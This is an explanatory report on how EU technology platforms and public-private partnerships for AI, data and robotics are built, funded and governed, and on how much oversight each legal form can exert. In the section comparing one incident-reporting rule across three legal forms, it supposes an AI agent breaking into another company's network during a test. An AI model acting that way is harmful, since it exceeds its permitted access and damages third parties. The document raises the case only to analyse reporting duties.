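# Technology platforms in AI governance: how public-private research bodies are built, what they coordinate and what oversight they provide

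## What a technology platform is and what it was meant to do

A technology platform, in the European Union's use of the term, is a standing forum in which companies, researchers and public authorities agree on a research agenda for one technology and seek funding for it. The earliest dates from 2001 and dealt with aircraft; later ones covered railways, hydrogen, microchips, steel, robots and organic farming. Those the European Commission, the EU's executive, recognises are called European Technology Platforms (ETPs). The Commission's *Strategy for European Technology Platforms* (2013) defines ETPs as industry-led forums that draw up research agendas and roadmaps for private and public funders to support. ETPs have no public money of their own. Reillon (2017), writing for the European Parliament's research service, counts them as the first type of public-private partnership in European research.

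Some of these forums grew into bodies with more funding and closer ties to the Commission. One of these bodies now advises on EU funding for AI, data and robotics. The EU is also using a related legal form to attract builders for very large AI computing sites.

### Inside a typical platform

The hydrogen and fuel cell platform, which held its first general assembly in January 2004, had the usual parts. The European Commission's *Technology Platforms* (2004), a stocktaking by officials from several departments, gives its history almost month by month. An advisory council of 35 senior people from industry, universities, civil society and the Commission headed the platform. The general assembly, with some 400 members, also included national officials, financiers and the coordinators of research projects already under way. Two steering panels oversaw the main documents, one for the research agenda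 and the other for the deployment strategy, a plan to bring the technology to market. A secretariat handled daily business. National governments had a "mirror group" to connect the platform's plans with their own research programmes.

The platform brought together projects that others paid for; it had no laboratories and awarded no grants. About 65 projects from the EU's previous research programme joined automatically, and all relevant new ones were to join too.

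Commission officials attended many platforms as observers, but here they ran the secretariat at first, and the plan was for an EU grant to support it afterwards. The Commission also ran the secretariats of the steel and embedded systems platforms when they began. Only some platforms received EU money for a secretariat or for particular activities. The 2013 strategy made all platforms pay for their own secretariats, though they could still compete for grants for particular tasks, such as writing a roadmap.

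Companies took the lead in setting up the platforms. In January 2004, 14 leading industry figures agreed with the responsible EU commissioner to set up a platform for embedded systems (the computers inside cars, aircraft and appliances), and chief executives signed its founding report that June. The robotics platform of October 2005 had 18 founding members, according to a Commission memo in Times Higher Education's *European Technology Platforms for Information and Communication Technologies* (2005). Sixteen were companies, including the robot makers KUKA and ABB and the defence groups Thales and BAE Systems. The other two were research organisations, France's CEA and Germany's Fraunhofer.

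Membership could mean a lot of work. In aviation, the members' experts put more than 500 person-months into the first research agenda, or over 40 years of one person's time.

### The problem: too little research money, in too many places

In March 2002 the EU's heads of state and government agreed in Barcelona that spending on research and innovation should approach 3% of GDP by 2010. Two-thirds of the new investment was to come from the private sector, according to the European Council's *Research and frontier technologies, education* (2002). The European Commission's *More Research for Europe* (2002) put spending in 2000 at 1.9% of GDP, with business paying 56% of the total. Two years later Commission officials calculated that research spending had been growing by 4% a year, far too slowly to reach the target.

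The second complaint was fragmentation. Europe's public funding for embedded systems research was an estimated €250 million a year, split among an EU programme, several national programmes, parts of two intergovernmental clusters and some regional schemes. The United States spent about €500 million. In aeronautics, European manufacturers had merged into a few large groups, but the research supporting them was still scattered.

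The Commission reasoned that a forum could help with both, because markets are often bad at generating ideas for long-term research when the outcome is uncertain and many parties have to act together. For example, a carmaker has little reason to develop a hydrogen fuel-cell car if nobody is planning filling stations, and nobody will plan the stations unless they expect the cars. If they all agree to one agenda with dates, each has a better reason to invest, and public funders can see which projects duplicate each other.

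That argument holds where poor coordination keeps investment down. The 2004 report contains evidence that it was often only part of the problem. Its entry on medicines attributes the drift of pharmaceutical research to the United States partly to faster-growing American health markets and to European public buyers' preference for cheap generics, neither of which a shared research agenda would change. The comparison for embedded systems likewise shows that funding was smaller as well as scattered, and a body with no budget could increase it only by persuading others to pay.

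### The mandate, and the regulators in it

The European Council, the summit of EU leaders, gave technology platforms their political mandate in March 2003. Its *Measures* (2003) called for platforms in which industry and technical experts would work with "regulators and financial institutions" to develop a strategy for important technologies, such as plant genomics and hydrogen.

Regulators had a place from the start as co-authors of an agenda, but the leaders did not ask them to supervise anyone through the platform. Their involvement varied by industry. The aviation council counted regulators among its 35 members, alongside airlines, airports, manufacturers and governments. The planners of the medicines platform invited the European medicines agency to their meetings and wanted a structure that would involve regulators early. The robotics platform had no regulators among its founders. Aircraft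 and drugs cannot go on sale until a regulator has approved them, while most robots and software needed no such approval. This is probably why companies in aviation and medicine wanted regulators involved.

When regulation did come up, it was often as an obstacle. The 2005 memo names "outdated regulations" among the barriers that research agendas typically try to overcome. The 2013 strategy quotes the original mandate, which includes regulators, but its own list of participants names businesses, universities, national governments, NGOs and consumer groups, not regulators. It lists regulation among the non-technological barriers that an agenda should cover.

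### Three stages, and an adviser nobody has to obey

The European Commission's 2004 report divides the life of a platform into three stages.

In the first stage, the stakeholders meet, agree on a "vision document" that looks 10 to 20 years ahead, settle on a structure and hold a launch event. Industry is supposed to take the initiative in these "industry-led" platforms, but according to the report, the Commission's own drive had often been instrumental, and its staff had usually brought the main actors together, for instance by organising a large conference.

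In the second stage, the members publish the strategic research agenda, which lists research priorities with timeframes and expected results. They also prepare a deployment strategy that covers matters such as patents, rules and the state of the market. In addition, they look for ways to raise money, identify gaps in education and training, and explain to the public why the technology deserves a concentrated European effort.

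The third stage is carrying out the agenda, which the platform mostly leaves to others. The officials expected most agendas to go forward through the EU's ordinary open calls, in which any research team can compete. For the few that would be too large for open calls, they proposed joint technology initiatives, which joint undertakings (legal bodies with their own budgets) could run. A candidate had to show that the science was new enough, that the economic benefits were broad, and that no existing funding instrument could do the job.

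A platform gained no rights at any stage. The Commission was "not in any way bound" by its views, results or recommendations, and a field could receive EU research money without having a platform. According to the 2005 memo, the Commission set aside no research budget for platform members and gave them no privileged access to EU funds. Their project proposals went through the same evaluation as everyone else's.

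In practice the advice influenced what the EU funded. By 2004 the Commission had aligned the work programme for aeronautics research, worth about €850 million, with the aviation council's agenda. *European Technology Platforms evaluated*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, reports that platforms were "reasonably satisfied" with their influence on the topics of the Seventh Framework Programme, the EU research budget for 2007 to 2013. This is the platforms' own assessment, but the aeronautics case is consistent with it. For the next budget, Horizon 2020, the Commission promised to take full account of the relevant parts of platforms' agendas. Some national governments had also begun to align their aeronautics programmes with the shared agenda by 2004, but more slowly than the Commission.

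### From aircraft to AI: a timeline

- June 2001: the Advisory Council for Aeronautics Research in Europe starts work at the Paris Air Show. Rail follows in November 2001 and road transport in December 2002, all before the leaders' mandate.
- March 2003: the European Council calls for European technology platforms.
- October 2005: robotics companies launch the European Robotics Platform.
- May 2006: the research commissioner, Janez Potočnik, counts 29 platforms in CORDIS's *Potocnik outlines key role for technology platforms under FP7*, and warns that there is room for only a limited number.
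- 2007 to 2013: the EU sets up five joint technology initiatives to carry out the agendas of some established platforms, as Reillon (2017), in *Joint Technology Initiatives*, recounts.
- July 2013: the Commission reviews the field against new criteria and publishes a list of 38 recognised platforms, up from 36. Robotics and high-performance computing are both on it.
- June 2014: the Commission and euRobotics, an association speaking for 180 companies and research organisations, launch a partnership named SPARC. The European Commission's *EU launches world’s largest civilian robotics programme* (2014) promises €700 million of public money.
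- October 2014: the Big Data Value Association signs a similar agreement. The European Commission (2014) earmarks over €500 million for it, against €2 billion from the private partners.
- June 2021: the Commission and a new association, Adra, sign the AI, Data and Robotics (ADR) Partnership. Adra's *European Commission and the AI, Data and Robotics Association sign partnership* (2021) gives the sums as €1.3 billion from each side up to 2030.
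- Early 2026: the EU adopts a regulation that allows public support for AI gigafactories, planned computing sites with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a Commission estimate of at least €4–5 billion per site.
- July 2026: the Commission invites bids for seven such sites, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reports. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, puts the call at €30 billion, with only about €1 billion committed.
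- October 2026: no bids have come in, and the Commission moves the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).

Robotics is the easiest line to trace. The 2005 robotics platform was on the 2013 list under a joint name with euRobotics, which became the private side of SPARC. In 2021 euRobotics co-founded Adra with the Big Data Value Association and three associations of AI researchers. The gigafactories are less directly connected to the platforms. They come under the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputing, and the 2004 report had proposed joint undertakings as the legal form for agendas too big for ordinary grants.

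The large change came in 2014, when the EU attached a budget to the advice. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Contractual public-private partnerships in research* (2017) describes the main feature of arrangements like SPARC, the robotics partnership, as prior consultation of industry on the topics of research calls. Horizon 2020 reserved €7.15 billion for ten of them, almost a tenth of the programme's budget. The public side kept the right to decide. A slide presentation titled *SPARC* lists "recommendations" as the private side's output and "decisions and funding" as the public side's.

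### Coordination, oversight and four powers

Everything described so far is coordination, in which parties who remain free to act as they like align their plans because each expects to gain. Oversight is the power to see what developers do, judge it independently, and make them change it. The two are easy to confuse because the same people may take part in both, but the difference matters when a company dislikes the outcome. The 2004 report recommended that members be free "to enter or leave" a platform, which is sensible for a planning forum but unsuited to oversight, which is needed most for companies that would rather leave.

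Where such a body falls between coordination and oversight depends on which of four powers it has: to obtain information, to give advice, to attach conditions to funding, and to compel action.

The power to see is access to information about what developers are doing, including information they would prefer to keep private. The original platforms had this power only in a limited form. The aviation council, for example, launched an "observation platform" to monitor how its members were carrying out the agenda. It tracked research progress, and the council relied on members to share information voluntarily.

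The platforms were good at advising, but advising is the only one of the four powers that oversight can do without. An inspector who sees a danger and can order a remedy does not need to recommend research topics.

Platforms had no money to give, so they could not attach conditions to funding. Reillon also says that without dedicated funding they remain structures for coordination and advice. The later partnerships do have funding, but the Commission holds it, so an association can at most recommend a condition for the Commission to impose.

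The closest thing the system had to a power to compel applied to the platforms themselves. Under the 2013 strategy, the Commission was to evaluate each platform every two to three years on criteria such as openness and industrial commitment. A platform without recognition lost the Commission's promise to take its agenda into account. Its member companies lost a channel of influence but could still develop and sell whatever they liked.

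Independent judgement is separate from all four powers, and the platforms' design made them weak on it. The companies that would carry out the research also led the drafting of the agenda, and evaluations between 2008 and 2010 noted the risk of capture by "big" players. More money would not have fixed this weakness. Conditions on funding also bind a company only as long as it wants the grant. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can decline European support and fund its work with money from investors and customers. Only the power to compel works on such a company, and that power has to come from law.

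## Choosing the legal form

Only law can compel an unwilling company, and the legal forms open to a technology platform differ in how much legal force they have. An informal forum has none. A co-programmed partnership rests on a memorandum of understanding, which neither side can enforce in court. A joint undertaking is a legal body set up by an EU regulation, and it can hold its members to the agreements they have signed.

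The table uses the ADR Partnership as the example of a co-programmed partnership.

| | Informal forum | Co-programmed partnership | Joint undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Nobody has to | The Commission and one association, but not the association's member companies | The Council of the EU adopts a regulation, and companies join on its terms |
| Who votes | The members, under rules they write themselves | Nobody: a joint board works by agreement | A board of the members |
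| Who holds the budget | The members, who pay for the secretariat | The Commission | The joint undertaking |
| Who audits | Nobody, though the Commission reviews performance | Nobody audits the partnership; the Commission evaluates it and can audit the grants | The European Court of Auditors |
| What it can make a member do | Nothing | Nothing, unless the member holds a grant | Pay its subscription and keep to the regulation and its contracts |
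| How it ends | The members stop meeting | On a fixed date, or earlier if either side pulls out | The regulation expires or the Council repeals it |

### The informal forum

European Technology Platforms decide on their own governance. Under the European Commission's 2013 strategy, they do not need legal personality, the status that lets a body own property, employ people, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, though the strategy notes that it "might facilitate transparency". If a platform has no legal personality, other organisations, such as existing associations, have to employ its staff and rent its office. According to the European Commission's 2004 report, an association of aerospace manufacturers and one of aeronautical research centres jointly provided the aviation council's secretariat.

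The secretariat receives no public money, so there is no public spending to audit unless the forum wins a grant. The Commission reviews performance every two to three years. In the 2013 round, officials from several departments assessed each platform, and the commissioner responsible for its field decided whether to recognise it.

The main advantage of a forum is that it can be set up quickly. A conference in June 2003 recommended a European partnership on hydrogen, and the platform's general assembly met seven months later. This makes a forum a good first choice for founders who do not yet know whether rival companies will agree on anything. However, a forum is poorly suited to binding its members to obligations, since they can leave at will.

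### The partnership: the ADR memorandum clause by clause

The ADR Partnership's founding document is the 23-page *Memorandum of Understanding for the Co-programmed European Partnership* (ADRA and European Commission, 2021). Under its preamble, the memorandum is not legally binding, creates no contractual obligations "under any law or legal system", and makes neither side liable to the other.

Only two parties sign the agreement. The Commission signs for the EU, and Adra, a non-profit association based in Brussels, signs for its members. A company that joins Adra therefore does not itself sign an agreement with the EU.

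**Commitments.** Each side only "envisages" spending up to €1.3 billion. The Commission undertakes to consult Adra when preparing calls for research proposals and to "duly take into account" its advice. Committees of national representatives still give their views on the topics afterwards. Adra's members are to contribute entirely in kind and at least match what the EU pays. The EU pays research teams that win open calls directly, so Adra never holds the money.

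A Commission official and a representative of Adra's side co-chair the partnership board, where the two sides "should agree on all issues" concerning their cooperation. The memorandum contains no voting rule, quorum or way to break a deadlock, so each side in effect has a veto over joint decisions. But the Commission can fund research without the board's consent, so a deadlock would hurt Adra more.

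The board may invite regulators, certification bodies and civil society organisations as observers. It also calls the meetings of a group of national officials, who can give opinions and make proposals. The drafting is less clear on whether there must be an advisory committee of outside experts, because one paragraph states that it "will advise" on priorities and the next that the partners "may form" one.

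**Monitoring.** Adra's side submits a brief report every year and a full one every second year, covering progress, contributions and how the partnership is run. The partners themselves supply the evidence, under confidentiality rules. The Commission carries out an interim and a final evaluation, based partly on a self-assessment by Adra's side.

If the members contribute much less than planned, the board may recommend corrective measures to them. If those measures are not enough, it may recommend that the Commission cut its own contribution to match. This is the toughest sanction in the memorandum, but it would reduce funding for every research team in the field, including teams whose employers had contributed in full. The partners may also keep the record of members' contributions in anonymised form, in which case the board might not learn which company had fallen short.

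Either side can announce at any time that it intends to end the partnership, by registered letter giving its reasons. Either can also ask to end it early if they cannot settle a disagreement about what the memorandum means. Otherwise the partnership runs until 31 December 2030. The Commission can launch calls until the end of 2027, and the final three years are for finishing the work.

No clause deals with dangerous capabilities, testing before release or incidents. The three general objectives are European sovereignty over the technology, European leadership in it, and a strong competitive position. The closest references to safety are in two of the more specific objectives, which concern "human-centred / trustworthy" AI, data and robotics. One proposed indicator of scientific progress is how often research papers use terms related to trustworthiness, which would mainly measure a change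 in vocabulary.

The memorandum has more on how the partnership should influence regulation than on regulators' influence over the partnership. After eight years, about a quarter of the projects should be providing input to regulation and certification. Members can also count "guiding the development of standards and regulation" towards their contribution, if the board has approved the activity in its annual plan. A company could therefore include the time its staff spend on shaping AI rules. Some of this work is useful because regulators need technical advice, but it also gives companies credit for helping to write rules that will apply to them.

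### The joint undertaking: law, money and a harder test

The legal basis for joint undertakings is Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which in 2004 was Article 171 of the European Community treaty. The article allows the EU to create joint undertakings, or any other structure it needs, for the "efficient execution" of its research programmes. This research purpose limits what else such a body can do.

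Commission officials proposed this form in 2004 for the largest research agendas. They wanted the body to manage public and private funds together, with capital from the EU, companies, individual member states and the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender. Members could contribute in kind, but someone would first have to value their assets. The officials also pointed out that partners would find it very hard to get an EIB loan without a suitable corporate structure, which a forum lacks.

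They proposed to select candidates in three steps:

1. Science and technology. The research had to produce new knowledge that could lead to competitive products or services, and the agenda needed roadmaps with realistic, measurable milestones. A topic could drop out because it promised no breakthroughs or was too narrow.
2. Economic benefits. The promoters had to supply a rigorous business plan with the expected market, jobs and turnover. The assessors would also look at the risk of failure and at whether private research spending was in proportion to the promised gains. Doubts about the economic impact could end a candidacy.
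3. European added value. The work had to be realistic only at European level and beyond the reach of existing funding instruments. The main companies had to confirm that they would provide money and staff over a long period, and public authorities had to have endorsed the agenda.

The third step did the most to identify serious candidates, because it required commitments before the body existed. None of the criteria concerned danger to the public, so a technology could qualify on scale, profit and commitment alone.

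CORDIS's *Industry must now make the case for JTIs, says Commission* reports that in June 2005, when 25 platforms were operating, the Commission named six fields that might qualify: hydrogen and fuel cells, aeronautics, medicines, nanoelectronics, embedded systems, and the monitoring of environment and security. The Commission left it to companies and member states to prove the case for each. It also left open the possibility of a different legal form, such as a non-profit organisation or a private limited company.

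#### Galileo

In May 2002 the Council created an early joint undertaking, the Galileo Joint Undertaking, to manage the development of Europe's satellite navigation system. Its founding members were the European Community and the European Space Agency. The European Investment Bank could also join, as could companies that subscribed at least €5 million, or €250,000 for small and medium-sized firms.

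Galileo's administrative board, made up of its members, took all strategic decisions on the programme, its finances and its budget. One of the three seats on the executive committee was reserved for the private sector, to be filled once companies had joined. Admitting a new member required 75% of the board's votes, so existing members could turn an applicant down. Technology platforms, however, have to stay open to new members.

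Even with money and a vote, no company could become a member until the undertaking had finished the tender for the concession to deploy and operate the system. Otherwise, a bidder could have sat on the board that was preparing the contract it wanted. An AI body that buys computing equipment from its members, or tests their models, would face the same conflict and could likewise keep interested companies off its board until it has made the decision that affects them.

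A joint undertaking can claim a subscription of this kind, whereas Adra's €1.3 billion is only what the association expects its members to spend. Joint undertakings also face stricter outside scrutiny, since the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examines their accounts every year. And because a regulation establishes the joint undertaking, it does not end if one company leaves. But joint undertakings take longer to set up. The Commission planned to begin selecting joint technology initiatives in early 2005, and the EU set up none of them before 2007.

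### One rule in three legal forms

Suppose the founders of an AI platform want every member to report serious AI incidents within 15 days. During a test, one member's AI agent breaks into another company's network, and the member would prefer not to report it.

In a forum, the rule that members must report incidents would be in a charter they write themselves. If the other members found out that a company had not reported an incident, they could expel it. A forum without legal personality could not sue, and a court might well regard the charter as a statement of good intentions. The Commission could in theory make incident reporting a condition for recognising a platform, but withdrawing recognition would punish the members that had reported their incidents along with the one that had not.

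A partnership has more places to put the rule:

- In the memorandum it would bind nobody, and the company is not a party to the memorandum anyway.
- In Adra's own membership rules it could have some effect. The memorandum leaves Adra free to arrange its internal governance, and an association can expel a member that breaks its rules. The members would first have to accept the rule, though, and an expelled company would lose only its influence on research topics.
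- In a grant agreement it would be a real obligation. The Commission could stop paying a company that broke it. But the duty would normally cover only the funded project, so an incident with the company's main commercial model would fall outside it.

If incident reporting fits the research agenda, the memorandum allows the board to approve a shared reporting system as an activity that members may count towards their contribution. This would help pay for the system, but companies could still decline to use it.

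In a joint undertaking, the reporting rule would be strongest in the founding regulation. The Council would adopt the regulation, so the companies could not vote the rule down, and it would bind every member by law. The undertaking could enforce it by suspending funding and taking a company to court. If the founders left the rule to the undertaking's board, the companies on a board like Galileo's could vote on their own reporting duty and might weaken it.

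Even the strong version places no duty on a company that neither joins the undertaking nor applies for funding. Article 187 exists for running research programmes, so it is an awkward basis for a duty on every AI developer in Europe. That duty belongs in general legislation, such as the EU's AI Act. A company that fails to report an incident also runs little risk unless somebody can discover it, so the regulation would need to include a right to inspect members' records or systems as well as the 15-day deadline.

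A forum or partnership is therefore enough for founders who mainly want a shared research agenda. If they want incident reports from companies reluctant to send them, they need at least a joint undertaking with inspection rights, or general legislation if those companies are unlikely to join.

### What the 2028–2034 reform would change

The ADR memorandum allows no new calls after 2027, so any successor will come under the EU's next research programme, which starts in January 2028. That programme's rules are still under negotiation. One reason for changing them is that a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank, described the structure and governance of partnerships as inefficient.

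ERA-LEARN's *Horizon Europe 2028-34 (FP10)*, a page from an information service on European research partnerships, summarises the proposal the Commission presented in July 2025. The memorandum of understanding would become the standard form for all partnerships, with joint undertakings allowed only in "duly justified cases". Public bodies from at least five member states would have to take part, and the partners would have to contribute at least as much as the EU. Each partnership would also need a plan for phasing out EU funding.

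For a body like the ADR Partnership, the requirement for five member states would be the biggest change. National governments now only advise it, through their group of officials, but under the proposal some would become partners and share the costs. The proposal would also change how members contribute. It lists payments into the partnership's budget and co-financing of members' own projects, but not the additional activities, such as work on standards and regulation, that Adra's members can count today.

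Christian Ehler, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the programme, proposed nearly the opposite in his draft report of March 2026, which made joint undertakings and their counterpart for joint national programmes the default. It replaced the memorandum with a contract and set a minimum EU contribution of €2 billion per partnership. The ADR Partnership, at up to €1.3 billion, would be too small to qualify on its own. René Repasi, who drafted the Parliament's report on the accompanying Council decision, asked for independent scientific advice in each partnership's governance and an independent evaluation before any renewal.

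A contract would matter for oversight because each side could enforce it against the other. But it would bind Adra's members only if they signed it or Adra's own rules required them to follow it.

On 26 June 2026, the EU member states agreed on a partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034. According to ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026), they want the EU, national or regional authorities and companies to develop, pay for and monitor partnerships together. One legal framework would cover all joint undertakings. According to the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), the text also clarifies the contractual arrangements behind partnerships and limits how much of the collaborative research budget partnerships can use.

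Unlike the ADR memorandum, the member states' text would also allow the Commission to reduce, suspend or end a partnership's EU funding if the partnership does not meet its requirements. This is a much firmer power than a board's right to recommend a cut. But the requirements cover areas such as open membership, transparent governance, monitoring and data. The Commission could use the sanction against a partnership that ignored AI incidents only if incident reporting were one of its requirements, and the whole partnership would lose the money even if only one member was at fault.

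The negotiations are behind schedule. In its June note, the Council expected the Parliament's research committee to vote on 10 September 2026, but the committee voted on 10 November. It adopted its position on the main regulation by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The committee wants a budget of €200 billion rather than the €175 billion the Commission proposed. It also wants a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on partnership topics and help draft calls, work in which associations like Adra now have a privileged role.

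The full Parliament still had to approve that position, and talks can start only once the member states have agreed on a complete mandate, including funding. In late November the EU's long-term budget was still under negotiation, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). Anyone planning a successor to the ADR Partnership in December 2026 therefore does not yet know whether it will be based on a memorandum, a contract or a regulation.

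## Choosing the members and sharing out influence

A platform that cannot demand information, whatever its legal form, has to rely on what its members choose to share. The members also write its advice. An AI platform without a frontier developer has to study the most capable models from the outside, and one without consumer groups may plan years of research without input from the people the results will affect. The founders' decisions about who may join and who may vote therefore largely determine what information a platform can get and whom it serves.

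### The 2008 evaluation

The fullest figures on who joined the platforms come from an evaluation of 34 of them that the Commission ordered in 2008. The evaluators surveyed members and stakeholders, and nearly 950 responded. *The European Commission and European Technology Platforms* (Moodie, 2010), a doctoral thesis, reproduces the results. Industry made up 45% of participants, universities and research institutes 40%, government bodies 9% and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 3%.

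The evaluators also asked whether all the relevant groups had a place in the respondent's platform. 66% thought so and 15% did not.

That 66% is weak evidence of balance, because the question went to people who were already taking part. A consumer group that had never heard of the platform, could not afford to attend or had been refused membership had little chance to answer. As Moodie points out, more than 80% of the participants came from industry and research, the two groups with the least reason to feel left out. If NGOs made up 3% of those who answered, they were about 28 people, fewer than one per platform. Even if all 28 had complained, the result would have moved by at most three percentage points.

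The same problem affects a figure that Potočnik, the research commissioner, presented to platform leaders as a great endorsement. According to CORDIS, over 90% of respondents said they would gladly renew their membership, but organisations that had already left in frustration would mostly have been missing from the sample.

A better survey would also have included groups that had left, groups that had applied unsuccessfully, and a sample of non-member consumer bodies and small firms in the same field. The evaluators did conclude that NGOs and consumers needed more representation and that a lack of resources often kept small firms from taking part.

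### Companies and researchers

Moodie gives several reasons why the Commission wanted companies to lead. Officials wanted research that would end up in products, and feared that researchers left to themselves would follow their own interests. Industry's share in EU research programmes had been falling since the mid-1990s. The platforms also had little chance of starting without the time and money of Europe's largest companies.

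There is a good case for giving companies a say in these bodies. They pay for most of the development that follows the research, and they know which results they could manufacture and sell. Their advantage in knowledge is even greater in AI, because a developer can study a model for months before outsiders get access.

But these reasons justify including companies more than they justify letting companies set the terms for everyone else. Top executives usually wrote the vision document before the wider membership started on the research agenda. More than half of the members in the 2008 survey had contributed to an agenda, but fewer had worked on a vision document. A consumer group that joined at the agenda stage could argue about the plan's priorities, but others had already fixed its purpose.

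Large firms also have influence that doesn't depend on how a platform allocates its seats. According to a consultant Moodie interviewed, Rolls-Royce had an employee in Brussels to maintain links with the Commission and regularly lent staff to the Commission. One of those staff was a leading member of the team that drafted the EU's security research programme for 2007 to 2013. The Commission acknowledged the problem in aeronautics and presented the platforms as part of the remedy. A company that makes its case in front of competitors and universities does have less control over the outcome than one that helps to write the programme. But a platform only has this effect if the company uses it instead of its private channels, and nothing stops the company from using both.

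Small firms make up over 90% of European companies, but they were scarce in the platforms because they could not spare the staff. A company of ten people could hardly have contributed much to an effort as large as the aviation agenda. Without small firms, a platform also misses out on knowledge, because in fields such as biotechnology, small companies founded by university researchers were becoming leaders. Lower fees help such firms only a little, as their main constraint is staff time. Short consultations, or a trade association that sends one expert on behalf of many firms, would probably help more.

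Researchers joined easily. They can check companies' technical claims, which makes them valuable to any platform that wants to judge a technology as well as promote it. However, many depend on grants whose topics the platform recommends. A robotics professor may disagree with a robot maker about which project should come first, but both are likely to want more money for robotics.

A platform's membership matters more as its advice gains weight. In 2009 four platform representatives, from plant science, mobile communications, chemicals and wind energy, asked for the platforms to have much more influence. Their paper is an appendix to the European Commission's *Strengthening the role of European Technology Platforms* (2010), the report of an expert group to which all four belonged. They wanted the platforms to write at least half of the topics in the main collaborative part of the EU research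 programme, and at least three-quarters by the programme's end. NGOs had a 3% share in these platforms, which would then have drafted most of the topics on which research teams could compete for public funding.

### National authorities and the mirror group

Governments' 9% share looks low for bodies that were supposed to coordinate national research. Moodie attributes it to governments' other channels, such as the committees through which they help shape EU research programmes. The platforms also tended to put national officials in separate mirror groups, as the hydrogen platform did.

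Andreas Dorda, an official at Austria's transport ministry, chaired the mirror group of the biofuels platform and was a delegate to several others. In his commentary for the European Commission's expert group, he wrote that member states in mirror groups were excluded from much of the information and many of the decisions. Most delegates lost interest and stopped coming to his meetings. This broke the link to national research programmes that the mirror group was mainly meant to provide.

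Dorda's counterexample was ERTRAC, the road transport platform, which gave member states seats in its plenary and other decision-making bodies. He wrote that this motivated them to work more closely with the platform.

He relies on one delegate's experience and gives no attendance figures for either arrangement. The expert group's chairman, Horst Soboll, also came from ERTRAC and so had an interest in its reputation. The explanation is still plausible, because officials have to justify the time and the trip to Brussels, which is hard when a meeting decides nothing.

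The expert group agreed with Dorda and recommended full membership for national authorities in a new type of platform, built around problems such as climate change. Full membership takes many officials. Giving each of the 27 member states one seat on each of the 36 platforms would have meant 972 seats. The group accepted that policymakers could not join every platform, and proposed a few large clusters partly for that reason. This objection is much weaker for a single AI platform, which would need far fewer officials.

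The choice of government representatives also matters. Dorda found that technical experts with direct power over national research funding reached agreement much faster than delegations that had to consult several ministries. Founders should not assume that a government's seat represents the public, because a ministry of industry may want much the same things for its national companies as the companies want for themselves.

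### What consumer organisations asked for

Monique Goyens of BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, wrote another commentary for the same expert group. She supported civil society's participation but warned against "cosmetic legitimacy", in which a platform invites NGOs so that their attendance makes its decisions look acceptable. This had already made some organisations reluctant to take part. Four of her conditions concern influence directly:

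- **Early involvement.** NGOs often arrived at the final stage, when they could object only by upsetting finished work and missing deadlines. Goyens wanted them there when the platform decided what to work on.
- **Funding.** A consumer organisation covers banking, energy, telecoms, food safety and much else with a small staff, and in each platform it meets people who work on one subject full time. It needs money to build up comparable expertise.
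- **Several seats.** One consumer group and one environmental group cannot represent everybody, because civil society disagrees with itself. Consumer organisations tend to oppose protectionism since it limits choice, while trade unions may defend local jobs. Several representatives can also stand up to industry more easily than one.
- **Recorded dissent.** If the published document has to include a group's disagreement, the platform cannot use the group's attendance as proof of its consent.

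She also asked for enough time to consult experts in the member states, and for agendas that would let NGOs attend only the meetings where they could contribute.

Goyens acknowledged that under these conditions decisions take longer, meetings cost more and the outcome is more often a compromise. The conditions may be too demanding for a platform that only wants to rank research topics in materials science. They are easier to justify for AI, where the people affected by a system often have no contract with the company that built it and no other way to reach its engineers.

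The European Commission's expert group recommended that civil society have full membership and receive public funding for its work, since industry money could compromise its independence. A platform that went against civil society's advice would have to say so and explain why.

### Adra's members, votes and board

Adra was founded twelve years after those recommendations. Its founders were euRobotics, the Big Data Value Association and three AI research associations (CAIRNE, ELLIS and EurAI), according to Adra's *About Us*. Adra had over 200 members in 2026, according to INESC-ID (2026), a Portuguese research institute that reported the figure when it joined.

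Adra's *Articles of Association* (2022) divide members into voting and non-voting groups. The table combines these rules with the fees in Adra's *Internal Regulations* (2021), which may have changed since.

| Member | Yearly fee in 2021 | Vote | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with more than 3,000 staff | €10,000 | Yes | Industry half |
| Company with 250 to 3,000 staff | €5,000 | Yes | Industry half |
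| Smaller company | €2,000 | Yes | Industry half |
| Start-up | €250 | Yes | Industry half |
| University or research institute | €2,000, or €500 if it has fewer than 50 staff | Yes | Research half |
| Association of essential value to Adra's purpose | €3,000 | Yes | Votes for candidates in one half |
| NGO, trade union or public body | €500 | No | None |

Members of a founding association pay fees up to 50% lower. Each voting member has one vote, whatever fee it pays. An ordinary resolution put to a vote needs separate majorities among the industry and research members, so companies cannot outvote universities however many of them join. An organisation that belongs only to a founding association has much less say because, according to Adra's *FAQs*, each founding association has a single vote on behalf of all its members.

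Half the directors on Adra's board come from industry and half from research, and each of the three fields has a third of the seats, according to its *BoD application form 2025* (2025). Companies elect the industry directors, and research organisations elect the research directors. euRobotics' *Introducing Adra* describes an early board of 18 members, six for each field.

One of the directors elected in 2025 was Monique Calisti, chief executive of Martel Innovate. The company's *Dr Monique Calisti elected to ADRA Board of Directors* (2025) highlights her record of leading European research and innovation projects. This experience is useful for a director, but it also shows that the people who advise on EU research can be much like those who carry it out. In its *Board of Directors Nomination* for the election planned for May 2026, Adra again sought candidates from industry and research.

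Adra's rules protect researchers from companies, and roboticists from being outnumbered by AI specialists. They do much less for everyone else, as a comparison with BEUC's conditions shows:

- Early involvement is possible. NGOs can take part in Adra's topic groups, which help to prepare the research agenda.
- Funding runs the wrong way. An NGO pays Adra €500 a year, and its rights as a member include no money for its time.
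- NGOs have no board seats at all.
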